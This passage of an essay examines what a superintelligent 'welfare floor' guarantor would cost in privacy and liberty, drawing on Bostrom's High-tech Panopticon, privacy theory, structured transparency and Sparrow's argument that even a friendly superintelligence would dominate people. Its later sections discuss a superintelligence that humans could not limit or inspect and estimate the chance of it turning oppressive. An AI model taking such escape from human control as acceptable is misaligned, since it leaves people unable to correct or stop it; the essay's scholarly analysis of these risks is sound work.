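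AI can also infer facts that bear directly on a welfare floor. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from many ordinary posts, and was right about 85 per cent of the time on two benchmarks. Removing the posts that the system cited as evidence reduced its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random, so people could in principle protect themselves by deleting a few revealing posts, though their writing style is harder to delete. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from unpublished drafts, including text from her school days.

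A cleverer guarantor needs less raw data because it can infer more from what it has. It might not need a camera in the kitchen if it could tell from a household's shopping, electricity use and messages that somebody there was going hungry. This spares people the camera, but the guarantor still learns the same fact about them, and the inference is itself a loss of privacy (whether it matters that only a machine draws it is a separate question). *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) makes a related point about conversations with AI, in which details that people disclose separately can together reveal things they did not expect. People would also find it much harder to control what a superintelligence can infer from a shopping list than to refuse a camera.

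To list the 800,000 people below the floor, the guarantor has to examine evidence about all 8 billion people on Earth. The list itself is very small. If everyone had a number, it would fit into about 1.5 megabytes, less than many phone photographs.

### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how much surveillance might be needed to prevent mass destruction, rather than to guarantee welfare. He imagined an invention that would let almost anyone destroy a city, and argued that a state could survive it only by monitoring everyone closely enough to stop anyone who started preparing an attack.

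In the system Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose, and he does not say whether the system would be worth having overall.

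He does not estimate what the tag would cost, but says that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the bill would have been about $1.08 trillion. By the figures in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), that was 1.2 per cent of world output in 2019 at market exchange rates, so his claim held only after adjusting for differences in prices between countries, which lowers the share to 0.8 per cent.

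The claim now holds both at market rates and when output is adjusted for purchasing power. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, which makes the bill $1.15 trillion. The IMF projects world output for 2026 at $126 trillion at market rates and $223 trillion with the adjustment, so the system would take 0.9 per cent of output on the first measure and 0.5 per cent on the second.

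The price of $140 also looks less hypothetical than it did. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay from March 2026, estimates that AI could look at one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million security cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, or roughly $300 a camera. According to the essay, a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, the cost per camera would fall below $140 in about four months. The estimate excludes cameras, networks and staff, and one frame every ten seconds is much less than the continuous video and sound that a freedom tag sends.

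Human review of the alarms might cost more than the surveillance itself. If the illustrative test ran once a day and an officer spent ten minutes on each false alarm, the review would require about 167,000 people working eight-hour days. If the test ran every ten minutes, it would require 24 million. A superintelligence could review the alarms instead, which would avoid that expense but remove the human judgement that Bostrom put between an alarm and the police.

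If these estimates are roughly right, a rich society could afford to watch everyone, but it would still have to work out what to look for.

### Why misery is harder to detect than weapon-making

Bostrom says that whether his system could work depends partly on how observable the dangerous actions are and whether they can be told apart from behaviour that should stay legal. Building a weapon is usually easy to observe and to distinguish, because it takes materials, equipment and a series of physical steps that few people take for any other reason. An inspector who visits the site can normally tell whether the alarm was correct.

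Misery often consists of not doing things, such as eating, going out or calling friends. But people also skip meals because they are fasting and stay at home because they are writing a novel. An inspector who finds someone sitting in a chair can't tell from that alone whether the person is miserable.

Rarity, however, makes would-be attackers harder to identify accurately. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide, and at that rate only about 1 alarm in 1,000 from the illustrative test would be real. But a weapon detector might have a far higher likelihood ratio because its signals are so distinctive, and people would forgive more mistakes when a miss could destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after a few such attacks the public would support jailing a hundred innocent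 people for every real plotter. The public would not accept that ratio for a welfare check if a false alarm led to anything like prison. They might accept it if a false alarm led only to a home visit, though in child protection the consequences can be much more serious.

Attempts to detect misery with sensors have so far had mixed results. *PULSE* (2026) reports that the GLOBEM project tested 18 algorithms for detecting depression on four datasets from phones and wearable devices. Many results were close to chance when an algorithm was trained on one dataset and tested on another. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study in which predictions of depression from location data were much worse in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students. Readings of emotion from the body are also inconsistent. According to *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), their accuracy across 19 datasets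 varied with the device, the procedure and the way researchers labelled the emotions.

These failures do not show that a superintelligence would fail too. The algorithms may have been too weak to use what was in the data, or the data may not have contained enough, and we can't tell which from a poor score. *PULSE* also reports that predictions of mood can be much stronger when researchers tailor the model to a particular country, which is some evidence for the first explanation. Staying at home all weekend may be a warning sign in one place and normal in another, and presumably the same is true of individuals. To recognise when a particular person was unhappy, a guarantor would then need a record of how that person behaves when things are going well, so it would have to monitor people closely for long periods in which nothing was wrong.

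The researchers also have no independent way to check who is depressed. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) used GLOBEM data from 497 University of Washington students, who wore fitness trackers and answered short questionnaires every week and a longer one at the end of term. It judged the sensor data against those answers. A guarantor could skip the trackers and send everyone the questionnaire, which would probably be more accurate and would let people decide what to reveal. That would be enough for the hermit, who can say he is happy in his hut, but it would miss people who hide their unhappiness and the captive, whose captors would fill in the form for her.

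## What monitoring costs in privacy, and whether technology can reduce it

A guarantor that monitored eight billion people would show other people almost none of what it saw. It would check a household's messages, shopping and electricity use, conclude that everyone there was above the floor, and take no further action. Whether the household has lost any privacy depends on what privacy is. Philosophers and lawyers mostly understand it as other people's lack of access to you, your control over information about yourself, or the movement of information in ways that suit the setting it comes from.

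On the access account, you lose privacy as others get to know you, reach you or pay attention to you. It is unclear whether a machine counts as one of those others. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak access, which is acquiring someone's information, from strong access, which requires that somebody perceive or understand it. A security camera has only weak access. The philosopher Kevin Macnish holds that a recording nobody watches takes no privacy away, so on his view a household has lost no privacy if nobody has watched its recordings.

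The control account leads to the opposite conclusion. The legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. A guarantor has to take that decision away from everybody, because if people could switch the monitoring off, captors would switch it off too. On this account, the household loses privacy even if the machine deletes everything a second later.

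Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity bases privacy on the norms of particular settings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts it with an older picture of privacy as closed curtains, and gives the example of an employee whose medical history reaches co-workers. The employee and a doctor could share the same facts without any breach. According to Register and colleagues, such a norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is and under what rule it is passed on. No existing norm lets a single receiver collect what people say at home, tell their doctors and spend, so the guarantor would breach many norms at once by collecting all of this.

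Nissenbaum accepts that a breach can be justified if the new flow serves the purposes of the setting, and wider social ends, better than the old norm did. People might come to accept a machine that listens for choking much as they accept a smoke alarm. But they would have accepted it only for that purpose, so using the same microphone to listen for tax evasion would be a new breach.

### Whether a machine can invade privacy

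In December 2005, after Americans learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring citizens outside the usual legal procedure, the federal judge Richard Posner (2005) defended the practice in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He argued that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy" because a computer is not sentient. He thought that computers even protect privacy when they sift the data for names and numbers of possible interest, because this keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the material. In his view, the only valid reason to stop officers from reading the rest would be a fear of blackmail or political intimidation. He thought this danger remote because the American government leaked too much to keep such abuse secret.

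If Posner is right, nearly all of a guarantor's monitoring is harmless. But his two supporting points are weaker for a superintelligence than they were for the NSA's computers. A superintelligence might be sentient, and there is no agreed way to tell. If it ran the system without human staff, there would also be no officials to leak.

Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, answers arguments like Posner's with a dilemma. If a machine understands the private data it analyses, it breaches privacy just as a human reader would. If it doesn't, a human has to finish the analysis, and the breach happens then. Müller thought the computers of his time did not understand the data. They matched patterns and flagged far too many people for anyone to act on the results without checking them. One American terrorism list held 325,000 names for more than 200,000 people, almost all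 of them presumably innocent.

A guarantor that could tell fasting from starvation would seem to understand what it saw, at least in any sense that matters to the person it was watching. If someone denies this, Müller's dilemma has a gap, since a machine could act without understanding and without a human involved. Kerr (2019) addresses this case in *Schrödinger's Robot*. He argues that machines already form reliable beliefs about people and act on them in ways that affect those people's chances in life, for example by refusing them a mortgage, and that this diminishes privacy even if the machine isn't conscious and no human learns what it believes.

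I think Kerr's argument is stronger than Posner's here, because a guarantor must act on what it infers in order to guarantee a welfare floor. Posner might be right about a machine that watched everyone but never acted.

A different answer is that people may see what the machine collects. Google once defended its scanning of email for advertising by comparing the computer to a dog that sees its owner naked. In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier replies that a dog can't remember the details or tell anyone. A person watched by a computer has no assurance that it isn't saving a copy, alerting someone or making a decision that a human will later see. Leaked documents had just revealed that the British agency GCHQ had collected millions of images from Yahoo users' webcams, many of them sexually explicit. Schneier concludes that even if nobody looks, "the very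 fact that they even could is what makes it surveillance". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) adds that a more intelligent watcher draws more, and subtler, information from the same material. People feel relaxed around machines partly because machines have been unintelligent, and a superintelligence would remove that reason.

Schneier concedes that there would be no reason to worry about a computer if someone could isolate it as completely as a dog is isolated, but he thinks this is impossible. The technical reply to the liberal objection is an attempt to do it. Two of the costs of monitoring, however, do not depend on information leaking out.

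### What people do when they think someone is watching

People who believe they are being watched may avoid lawful things that could look bad, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 suddenly revealed how much the NSA collected, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped by about 20 per cent after the leaks, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google's data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. After the leaks, searches fell for the terms that raters thought might get someone into trouble with the American government.

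Neither study was an experiment, so something other than fear may explain part of the change. Still, reading an encyclopedia article is a very innocent activity, and the users had no reason to think a human official would look at their particular visits. Posner's distinction between machine and human readers doesn't seem to have reassured them.

Monitoring by a guarantor would probably discourage different behaviour. Someone who didn't want a visit might stop fasting, avoid spending a week alone, or keep a bleak poem out of her diary. The size of the effect would depend on what followed an alarm. Few people would change their habits to avoid a free meal, but parents might change theirs a great deal if they thought an alarm could lead to their children being taken away.

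If a guarantor monitored people in secret, it would not deter them from speaking or acting freely, because they would not know they were being monitored. Anyone who thinks secret monitoring is worse than open monitoring must therefore believe that monitoring does some harm beyond this chilling effect.

### Shame and confession

Having to reveal personal information can hurt people even if nobody misuses it. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff made this point in 1998 against luck egalitarians, who think inequality is unfair when it results from bad luck but fair when people are responsible for it. To tell the difference, a luck egalitarian state has to learn how talented each citizen is. Wolff imagined a claimant who cannot find work although jobs are plentiful. *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth, 2013) quotes his description of this person, who has "not merely to admit but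 to make out a convincing case" that he or she is a failure. Wolff thought this would undermine self-respect even in a society of sincere egalitarians.

Firth replies that it would not. To be ashamed of lacking some quality, you have to believe that it contributes seriously to your worth as a person. Someone can long to sing beautifully without being ashamed of singing badly. Citizens of an ideal egalitarian society would not believe that a person's worth depends on marketable talent, so they could admit to having none without shame.

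One objection is that many people today say talent doesn't make anyone worth more, but are still ashamed of being unemployed. Firth thinks they don't fully believe what they say, and compares them to a woman who insists that her partner is faithful but gets jealous whenever he comes home late. This is plausible, but the reply then depends on people changing what they believe deep down. Firth accepts that people would feel ashamed in society as it is, and so advises care about conditional benefits. A superintelligent guarantor could easily arrive before attitudes change.

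Wolff's argument applies less directly to a guaranteed floor than to luck egalitarianism. The guarantee covers people regardless of fault, so the guarantor never has to establish that someone is poor through lack of talent. It may still need to know why someone is in need to choose the right help. Money is enough for someone whose house has flooded, but someone who can't cope with living alone needs a different kind of help, and being told so is more painful.

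With automatic detection, nobody would have to confess a failure by filling in a form or persuading a sceptical official. Wolff's related worry, that people feel insulted when they must keep justifying their claims, would mostly disappear. But his claimant also has to admit the failure inwardly, and Firth observes in a footnote that shame, unlike embarrassment, needs no observer. A woman who receives a food parcel she never asked for learns that the system has identified her as in need. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagined a state that sends letters with its benefit cheques telling people they are receiving extra because their talents are unmarketable. Under automatic detection, such a letter would reach even those who now avoid it by never applying.

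The guarantor could help people secretly, perhaps by arranging a job offer that looks like luck. That would spare them the shame, but it would also deceive them about their own lives, which many would resent more than the letter.

### The bomb-sniffing dog

A guarantor could reduce how much anyone learns about the people it monitors. In a talk on the future of surveillance, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) describes a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without tools, the officer can open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is never wrong, the officer learns only the fact that matters for security.

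Garfinkel thinks AI could do this for surveillance in general. Software can screen data before officials see it, for example by blurring faces in police video, and keep reliable logs of what it did. It is also unlikely to search the data for personal reasons, whereas NSA staff looked up former girlfriends often enough that the practice got a name, LOVEINT. And an agency can measure a program's error rate more easily than that of each officer's hunches.

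Some searches don't require anyone to collect the data. Suppose the police want to know whose phones were near three banks on the days they were robbed. They would usually obtain the records of every phone near each bank, which can mean tens of thousands of people. With secure multiparty computation, several parties can jointly compute a result from data that none of them can read. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper showing how the police could use it to learn only the one or two phone numbers that appear in all three sets of records.

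The dog also makes it harder for the officer to invent an alarm, because the owner of the bag can see that the officer used a dog and can hear whether it barked. A guarantor could copy this by fitting its sensors with a light that comes on when they report someone. The hermit would then know when to expect visitors, but the captive's captors would get the same warning.

Garfinkel's ideal dog is also never wrong, and he notes that the more accurate the dog is, the less it violates privacy. In the illustrative test used earlier for the guarantor, only 9 per cent of alarms were real. If the same share of the dog's alarms were real, the officer would open about ten innocent bags for every one that held a bomb.

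### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) turns this approach into a general framework. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, because it lets everyone learn the count without learning how anyone else voted. The framework draws on Nissenbaum's idea that people mainly want information to flow appropriately, but it does not specify which flows are appropriate.

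To see what it would take in a guarantor's case, imagine a sealed device in every home or on every wrist. It takes in sound, movement and pulse, analyses them on the spot, and after each check sends out one of two messages, "below the floor" or "not below". Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components, and the device needs all of them:

- Input privacy means that a system can process information without revealing it to those who run the system. The device provides this by keeping the recordings inside.
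- Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot work backwards to other facts. With only two possible messages there is little to work backwards from, though a long series of them, with times attached, would show when someone's life went wrong and for how long.
- Input verification gives the receiver reason to trust where the information came from. An electronic signature can prove that a message came from the captive's own device, but not that she was the one wearing it. If her captors smash the device, the guarantor has to treat its silence as an alarm.
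- Output verification lets an outsider check that the device ran the approved analysis and didn't, for example, report everyone who owned a certain book.
- Flow governance settles who can change any of this, and gives everyone with a stake in the information some assurance that its use will stay as agreed.

How much the device reveals is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of people below the floor and suppose the device is always right. The average information in one message, measured in bits, is:

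H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If 1 person in 10,000 is below the floor, a message about whether a given person is below it carries about 0.0015 bits on average. A message of "not below" carries only 0.00014 bits, because the guarantor was already nearly certain of it. A message of "below the floor" carries log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which is more than a third of the 33 bits needed to identify one person among 8 billion.

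So the device would collect almost no information from nearly everyone and a good deal from a few. The average is a poor guide to the loss of privacy, just as the average household's loss from fires is a poor guide to what a family loses when its house burns. Bits also measure how surprising a message is, not how much harm revealing it does. The same 13.3 bits could mean that a woman's heating has failed or that her husband has locked her in.

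A device that made mistakes would reveal less about a person with each alarm, but it would lead to more intrusion because somebody would have to check which alarms were real. If it were no more accurate than the illustrative test, most of the people it flagged would be above the floor, and they would lose privacy mainly through the visit to check the alarm.

Differential privacy, a well-known tool for output privacy, cannot help a guarantor find individuals in need, because it adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. It suits a census, where the users want totals. If each device added the noise to its own message, differential privacy would cap the likelihood ratio of an alarm at e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1 the cap is 2.7, so an alarm could raise the chance of real need only from 1 in 10,000 to about 2.7 in 10,000. For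 nine alarms in ten to be real, the ratio must be about 90,000, which requires an ε of at least 11.4, and at that setting the noise protects hardly anyone.

### What the device leaves unsolved

Trask and colleagues name three obstacles that have always made it hard to share information safely. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can usually do what they like with it. The bundling problem is that sharing one fact tends to reveal others, as when a driver shows her whole licence to prove her age. People often respond by appointing an overseer, which creates the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer knows more than anyone and needs overseeing too.

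The device is most effective at reducing bundling. Cryptography already lets a person prove her age without showing her name or address, and a two-message device can report one fact without revealing the rest of her life at home. But rescuers also need to know where to go, and they will do much better if they know whether to bring a doctor, food or the police. The device could keep these details locked until an alarm, which would reveal all of them even if it was false. People who never trigger an alarm would never reveal them.

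Recordings that never leave the device are hard for the guarantor to copy, but the alarm it sends is not. An insurer or employer who obtained the alarm could keep it for good, and Trask and colleagues admit that technology can never truly solve the copying problem. The device might also have to keep a long record of each person's ordinary behaviour to recognise unhappiness. Every home would then contain an intimate record that thieves, police and relatives might try to open.

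The framework doesn't address how much a monitor has to understand about the people in a house to tell fasting from starvation, or a quarrel from a beating. By Müller's reasoning, that understanding breaches their privacy before the monitor sends any message. Running the AI on a device in the home keeps the information from the guarantor, but the residents still live with something that understands them. It is hard to say how much of a loss that is. Many people would mind it less than being watched by a distant official, but some would mind it more than a camera.

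Technology can help most with recursive oversight, which is also where a superintelligence creates the most difficulty. Normally an auditor has to see the data to check how somebody used it. Cryptographic methods let the auditor confirm that a system ran the approved tests while seeing only the results. Garfinkel describes work from 2016 on zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without disclosing the evidence for it. An agency could use them to show that it was following a procedure the public had approved, even if the details stayed secret. Humans might be able to check such a proof even if they could not have written it, which matters if the guarantor is much cleverer than they are.

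But a proof about software doesn't rule out a second microphone hidden from that software. Somebody has to inspect the hardware, and if superintelligent machines design and build it, human inspectors may not know what to look for. Secure multiparty computation has a similar weakness. It typically keeps data secret only if at least one party follows the rules, so a single guarantor that ran all the parties, or could persuade them all to break the rules, could read all the data.

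### Changing what the device looks for

A device that can detect fear, hunger and confinement has the sensors it would need to detect political meetings. A software update might be enough to change what it detects, and could reach eight billion homes overnight. The devices would look the same afterwards and would still send only one bit, but that bit would now report whether a political meeting was taking place.

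This is a problem of flow governance. An American government report of 1973, quoted by Müller, said that people must have a way to stop others using information for a new purpose without their consent. Apple faced the same concern in August 2021, when it announced software that would check photos on their way from iPhones to its cloud storage against a database of known images of child abuse. Critics pointed out that a government could order the company to add other images. Their objection was about who would control the database, so it applied even if the cryptography was sound. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

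The most drastic defence against repurposing is a device that nobody can update. But it would keep its original mistakes, including any security hole that let strangers in, and could not adapt if society raised the floor. A milder defence is to require several parties to approve each change. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", recommends permissions that need several keys. He would also let AI search detailed data freely inside a secure boundary, provided it could report only specific threats and human investigators were limited to a fixed number of queries. Strong evidence of a threat would unlock more, much as a court issues a subpoena.

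Requiring several keys protects people only to the extent that the keyholders are independent. Giving each household a key would protect best against a bad update, but it would also let captors block a good one. A query budget suits counterterrorism better than a welfare floor. Investigators who may ask about only a thousand people a day cannot watch a nation. A guarantor can't accept such a limit, because a flood may put a million people below the floor in an afternoon and the guarantee covers all of them.

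These defences are valuable because they make repurposing harder and more visible, but they can't make it impossible unless society gives up the ability to correct the device. A liberal who accepts the device is therefore trusting whoever holds the keys, now and later, and cryptography cannot remove the need for that trust.

### Whether privacy techniques legitimise surveillance

By 2026 most of the parts were in use, though apparently nobody had combined them into a system that watches a whole population for need. Since 2018, some Apple watches have been able to detect a hard fall and call the emergency services if the wearer then lies still for about a minute, which is close to a one-bit device for a single misfortune. Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government had used secure computation to find tax fraud by looking for mismatches between companies' accounts without collecting the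 accounts. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) describes a study of pay gaps in Boston that began in 2013 and has run several times on wage data from different institutions, and another that drew on people working at 54 museums. The technology that listens to people is spreading faster than the technology that limits what it can pass on. As Register and colleagues point out, more and more people talk to chatbots and personal assistants, and some evidence suggests that they tell them things they might not tell another person.

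Yew and colleagues argue that privacy techniques can extend surveillance even when they work as promised. Their main example is Mastercard's 2018 sale of customer data to Google, which wanted to learn how its advertisements affected purchases in shops. Google said that its encryption prevented both sides from seeing each other's personally identifiable information. The encryption made it acceptable to join records that security worries and commercial caution might otherwise have kept apart, and advertisers could then track people's behaviour offline as well as online. Because many privacy laws cover only data that can identify someone, the companies could also present the exchange as outside those laws. Yew and colleagues quote a participant in another study who said that if someone is using their data, "then there's no privacy."

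Trask and colleagues anticipate some of this. They call their tools morally agnostic and say that someone could train an algorithm on perfectly encrypted records of people's online activity, then use it to manipulate them. They conclude that one must choose good ends as well as good means. Yew and colleagues make the stronger claim that the means affect which ends become politically possible.

Garfinkel's talk supports them, perhaps unintentionally. He observes that even someone who cared nothing for privacy couldn't get the government to put cameras in every home, because other people would refuse. He sees this as a reason to find technology that reduces the conflict. But the refusal is itself quite a strong protection, since it doesn't depend on anyone's keys or code. A sealed device that sends one bit might be the only kind of monitor people would accept in their homes. Once it was installed,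 the remaining obstacle to total surveillance would be the rule about updates.

The Mastercard deal is one commercial case and doesn't prove that better privacy tools generally lead to more monitoring. The Boston study used the same family of techniques and seems entirely benign. It differed because participants knew in advance which data the researchers would use and what they would compute, and chose to contribute. A guarantor could also disclose in advance which data it would use and what it would compute. But it could not let everyone choose whether to contribute, because some of the people it exists to find have someone else making their choices for them.

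## What the power to intervene costs in liberty

When a sealed device reports that someone is below the floor, somebody has to act on the report. How much the floor restricts liberty depends on what the guarantor is allowed to do, which could range from sending a leaflet to breaking down a door.

### Six powers, from advice to force

The mildest power is to inform people about help or danger. The guarantor can also offer help that people are free to refuse, or supply it without waiting for an answer. It can shield people from others who would harm or confine them, and it can remove them from a dangerous place. The strongest power is to override a choice that somebody has made about their own life. The hermit, the captive and the spender would call for different ones:

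| Power | Hermit | Captive | Spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells him what help exists | Fails, because her captors intercept the message | Warns him about the odds or about a fraud |
| Offering | Offers a warm room in the village | Fails, because her captors answer for her | Offers to hold his money for him |
| Supplying | Leaves food at the hut | Fails, because her captors take it | Replaces what he lost |
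| Shielding | Not needed, since nobody threatens him | Stops her captors from hurting or confining her | Stops the fraudster |
| Removing | Carries him out if he collapses in the snow | Takes her out of the house | Not needed |
| Overriding | Moves him to the village against his will | Needed only if she says she wants to stay | Controls how he spends |

Only a floor measured by what the hermit has could require the guarantor to override him, for example if he kept feeding his supplies to the birds. If the floor is a set of options, the guarantor has done enough once the hermit knows about the room in the village and can reach it.

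Freeing the captive takes force, but the force is used against her captors, and she gains liberty. More forceful powers therefore don't always reduce liberty more. Breaking down her door makes her much freer, even though it is more violent than freezing the spender's bank account, which restricts his liberty.

The guarantor could avoid controlling the spender by paying again whenever he loses everything. If the floor were $20,000 a year and he lost that much every month, this would cost $240,000 a year. A very rich society might think that a fair price for leaving him alone. But the money would go to casinos and swindlers, who would have a reason to seek out people like him. The guarantor would soon want to restrict the casinos, which would also take some liberty from people who gamble without ruining themselves.

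Even giving someone information might not be a mild intervention when a superintelligence does it. If the guarantor knew the hermit well enough to predict which sentence would bring him down to the village, saying that sentence would be hard to distinguish from moving him there itself.

The guarantor must be strong enough to defeat the captive's captors, so it would also be strong enough to move the hermit by force, even if the law allowed it only to leave leaflets at his hut. Whether the hermit loses anything if the guarantor never comes to move him depends on what freedom is.

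### Two ideas of freedom

If freedom means non-interference, people are free to the extent that nobody stops or coerces them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known account of this "negative liberty" in 1958. On this view, a power that the guarantor never uses takes away little freedom. If 1 person in 10,000 falls below the floor each year, someone who lives for 80 years has a 99.2 per cent chance of never needing a rescue. False alarms would interfere with people far more often than rescues would. With daily checks, the illustrative test from earlier would misfire about once every three years for the average person, which would mean nearly 30 pointless visits in a lifetime if every false alarm led to one. Someone who values only non-interference therefore has good reason to care about the guarantor's accuracy and much less reason to object to its power.

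The philosopher Philip Pettit defends the rival idea of freedom as non-domination, which he draws from the republican tradition. In his 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him. If freedom is non-interference, he seems to be as free as a neighbour with no master, and Pettit takes this as a reason to reject that idea.

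Pettit's idea is also more lenient in one way. A tax interferes with people, but it need not dominate them if the government that collects it has to answer to them. So a republican might accept frequent visits from a guarantor that people could control, but object to one they could not control, even if it never visited anybody.

### Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would still be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, superior computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to this future. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence want to ensure that it would care about human interests, which they call the Friendly AI problem. Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if the researchers solved it. His argument has four steps:

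1. Someone who can interfere arbitrarily in your choices dominates you, whether or not they ever do so.
2. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can effectively challenge and resist it.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. A superintelligence would therefore dominate people, however kind it was.

Sparrow takes the claim that nobody could limit a superintelligence from the literature on Friendly AI, where it is the reason for wanting the AI to be friendly. He doesn't discuss welfare floors, but his argument fits a superintelligence that guarantees one well, because its job is to intervene in people's lives.

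He considers the suggestion that a superintelligence might act as an executive that asks people what they want and then does it. He grants that AI can often help people this way, but says power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify its actions in terms citizens accept, and citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. An obedient superintelligence would meet the first condition but not the second, because people could not stop it if it no longer listened to them.

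A harder case for Sparrow is a superintelligence that is certain never to turn on people because it will never want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but he still thinks the superintelligence would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow is unsure whether a machine with such limits would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He adds that permanently fixing its motives would make it more dangerous if its idea of human interests turned out to be wrong.

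It is difficult to separate a machine that never will want to harm people from one that cannot want to. Either would succeed if it did want to. If that is enough for domination, both machines dominate people. If it isn't, Sparrow needs another reason to object to the machine that simply never wants to harm them. The reason may be that a kind master could reconsider, so the slave depends every day on what the master decides. A machine that cannot want to harm people could not reconsider in this way, and people would depend on it only as a village depends on the dam above it. But if the guarantor's makers could still change its design, they would be the masters, and the question would be who controls them.

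Sparrow also expects that people would behave like pets, trying to please a superintelligence as dogs and cats please their owners to be fed. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Sparrow thinks they could not do this with a superintelligence. A guarantee removes part of the incentive to please it, because the guarantor has to feed even people who are rude to it. But the guarantor also judges who is below the welfare floor. If it may override people's choices, anyone who wants to be left alone has a reason to appear happy whenever it might be checking on them.

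Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that in some circumstances people might have to agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise this as a threat and not a promise. He also suspects that writers on Friendly AI overlook domination partly because powerful technology companies and their founders fund many of them. That might explain why few people make the argument about domination, but it doesn't show that Pettit is right about freedom.

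### Whether unlikely interference reduces freedom

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that an unused power does not in itself reduce freedom. In their view, people's freedom depends on which actions, and which combinations of actions, others would probably leave open to them. A robber who says "your money or your life" lets the victim keep either one but removes the combination. Powerful people often reduce freedom in the same way. An employee with a vindictive boss can speak her mind or keep her job, but probably can't do both.

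On this view, she is less free only to the extent that the boss is likely to retaliate. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could terrorise a community but prefers to live alone in a cave in the hills. If there is practically no chance that the giant will interfere with anyone, Kramer sees no reason to say that he makes the villagers less free. A reliable guarantor would be like this giant, except that it would intervene when someone was starving.

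Pettit's answer, which Sparrow could borrow, starts from Berlin's point that a prisoner does not become free by ceasing to want to leave. If he did, people could free themselves from any tyranny by learning to like it. Pettit argues that charming the warden does not free the prisoner either, even though it makes the warden more likely to unlock the door. Carter and Kramer can reply that a prisoner who has to be charming has lost the option of being rude and still walking out. That reply explains what is wrong with the warden's power, but by that account there is nothing wrong with a giant whom nobody has to charm. Pettit would still object to the giant, and there may be no neutral way to settle that disagreement.

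Sparrow's side can also argue on Carter and Kramer's own terms that the probability of interference isn't negligible. Let q be the chance that a guarantor starts to abuse its power in any given year, and suppose that this chance stays the same. The probability that it does so at some point within n years is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the annual probability that the guarantor becomes corrupt, is 1 in 1,000, the probability over a century is about 10 per cent. A corrupt guarantor could oppress all 8 billion people, rather than the single city a corrupt police chief can, and might never stop. With q at 1 in 1,000, the expected number of people it would start to oppress in its first year is 8 million, ten times the 800,000 whom the floor was meant to rescue in the earlier example. If oppression is as bad for each person as being below the floor, q has to be under 1 in 10,000 for the guarantor to do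 more good than harm even in that year, and lower still if the oppression lasts. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate q.

On Carter and Kramer's view, the hermit would lose very little liberty if the guarantor were known to be safe. But while its safety is uncertain, even someone who cares only about non-interference has a reason to want people to be able to stop it.

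### Rules, appeals and elections

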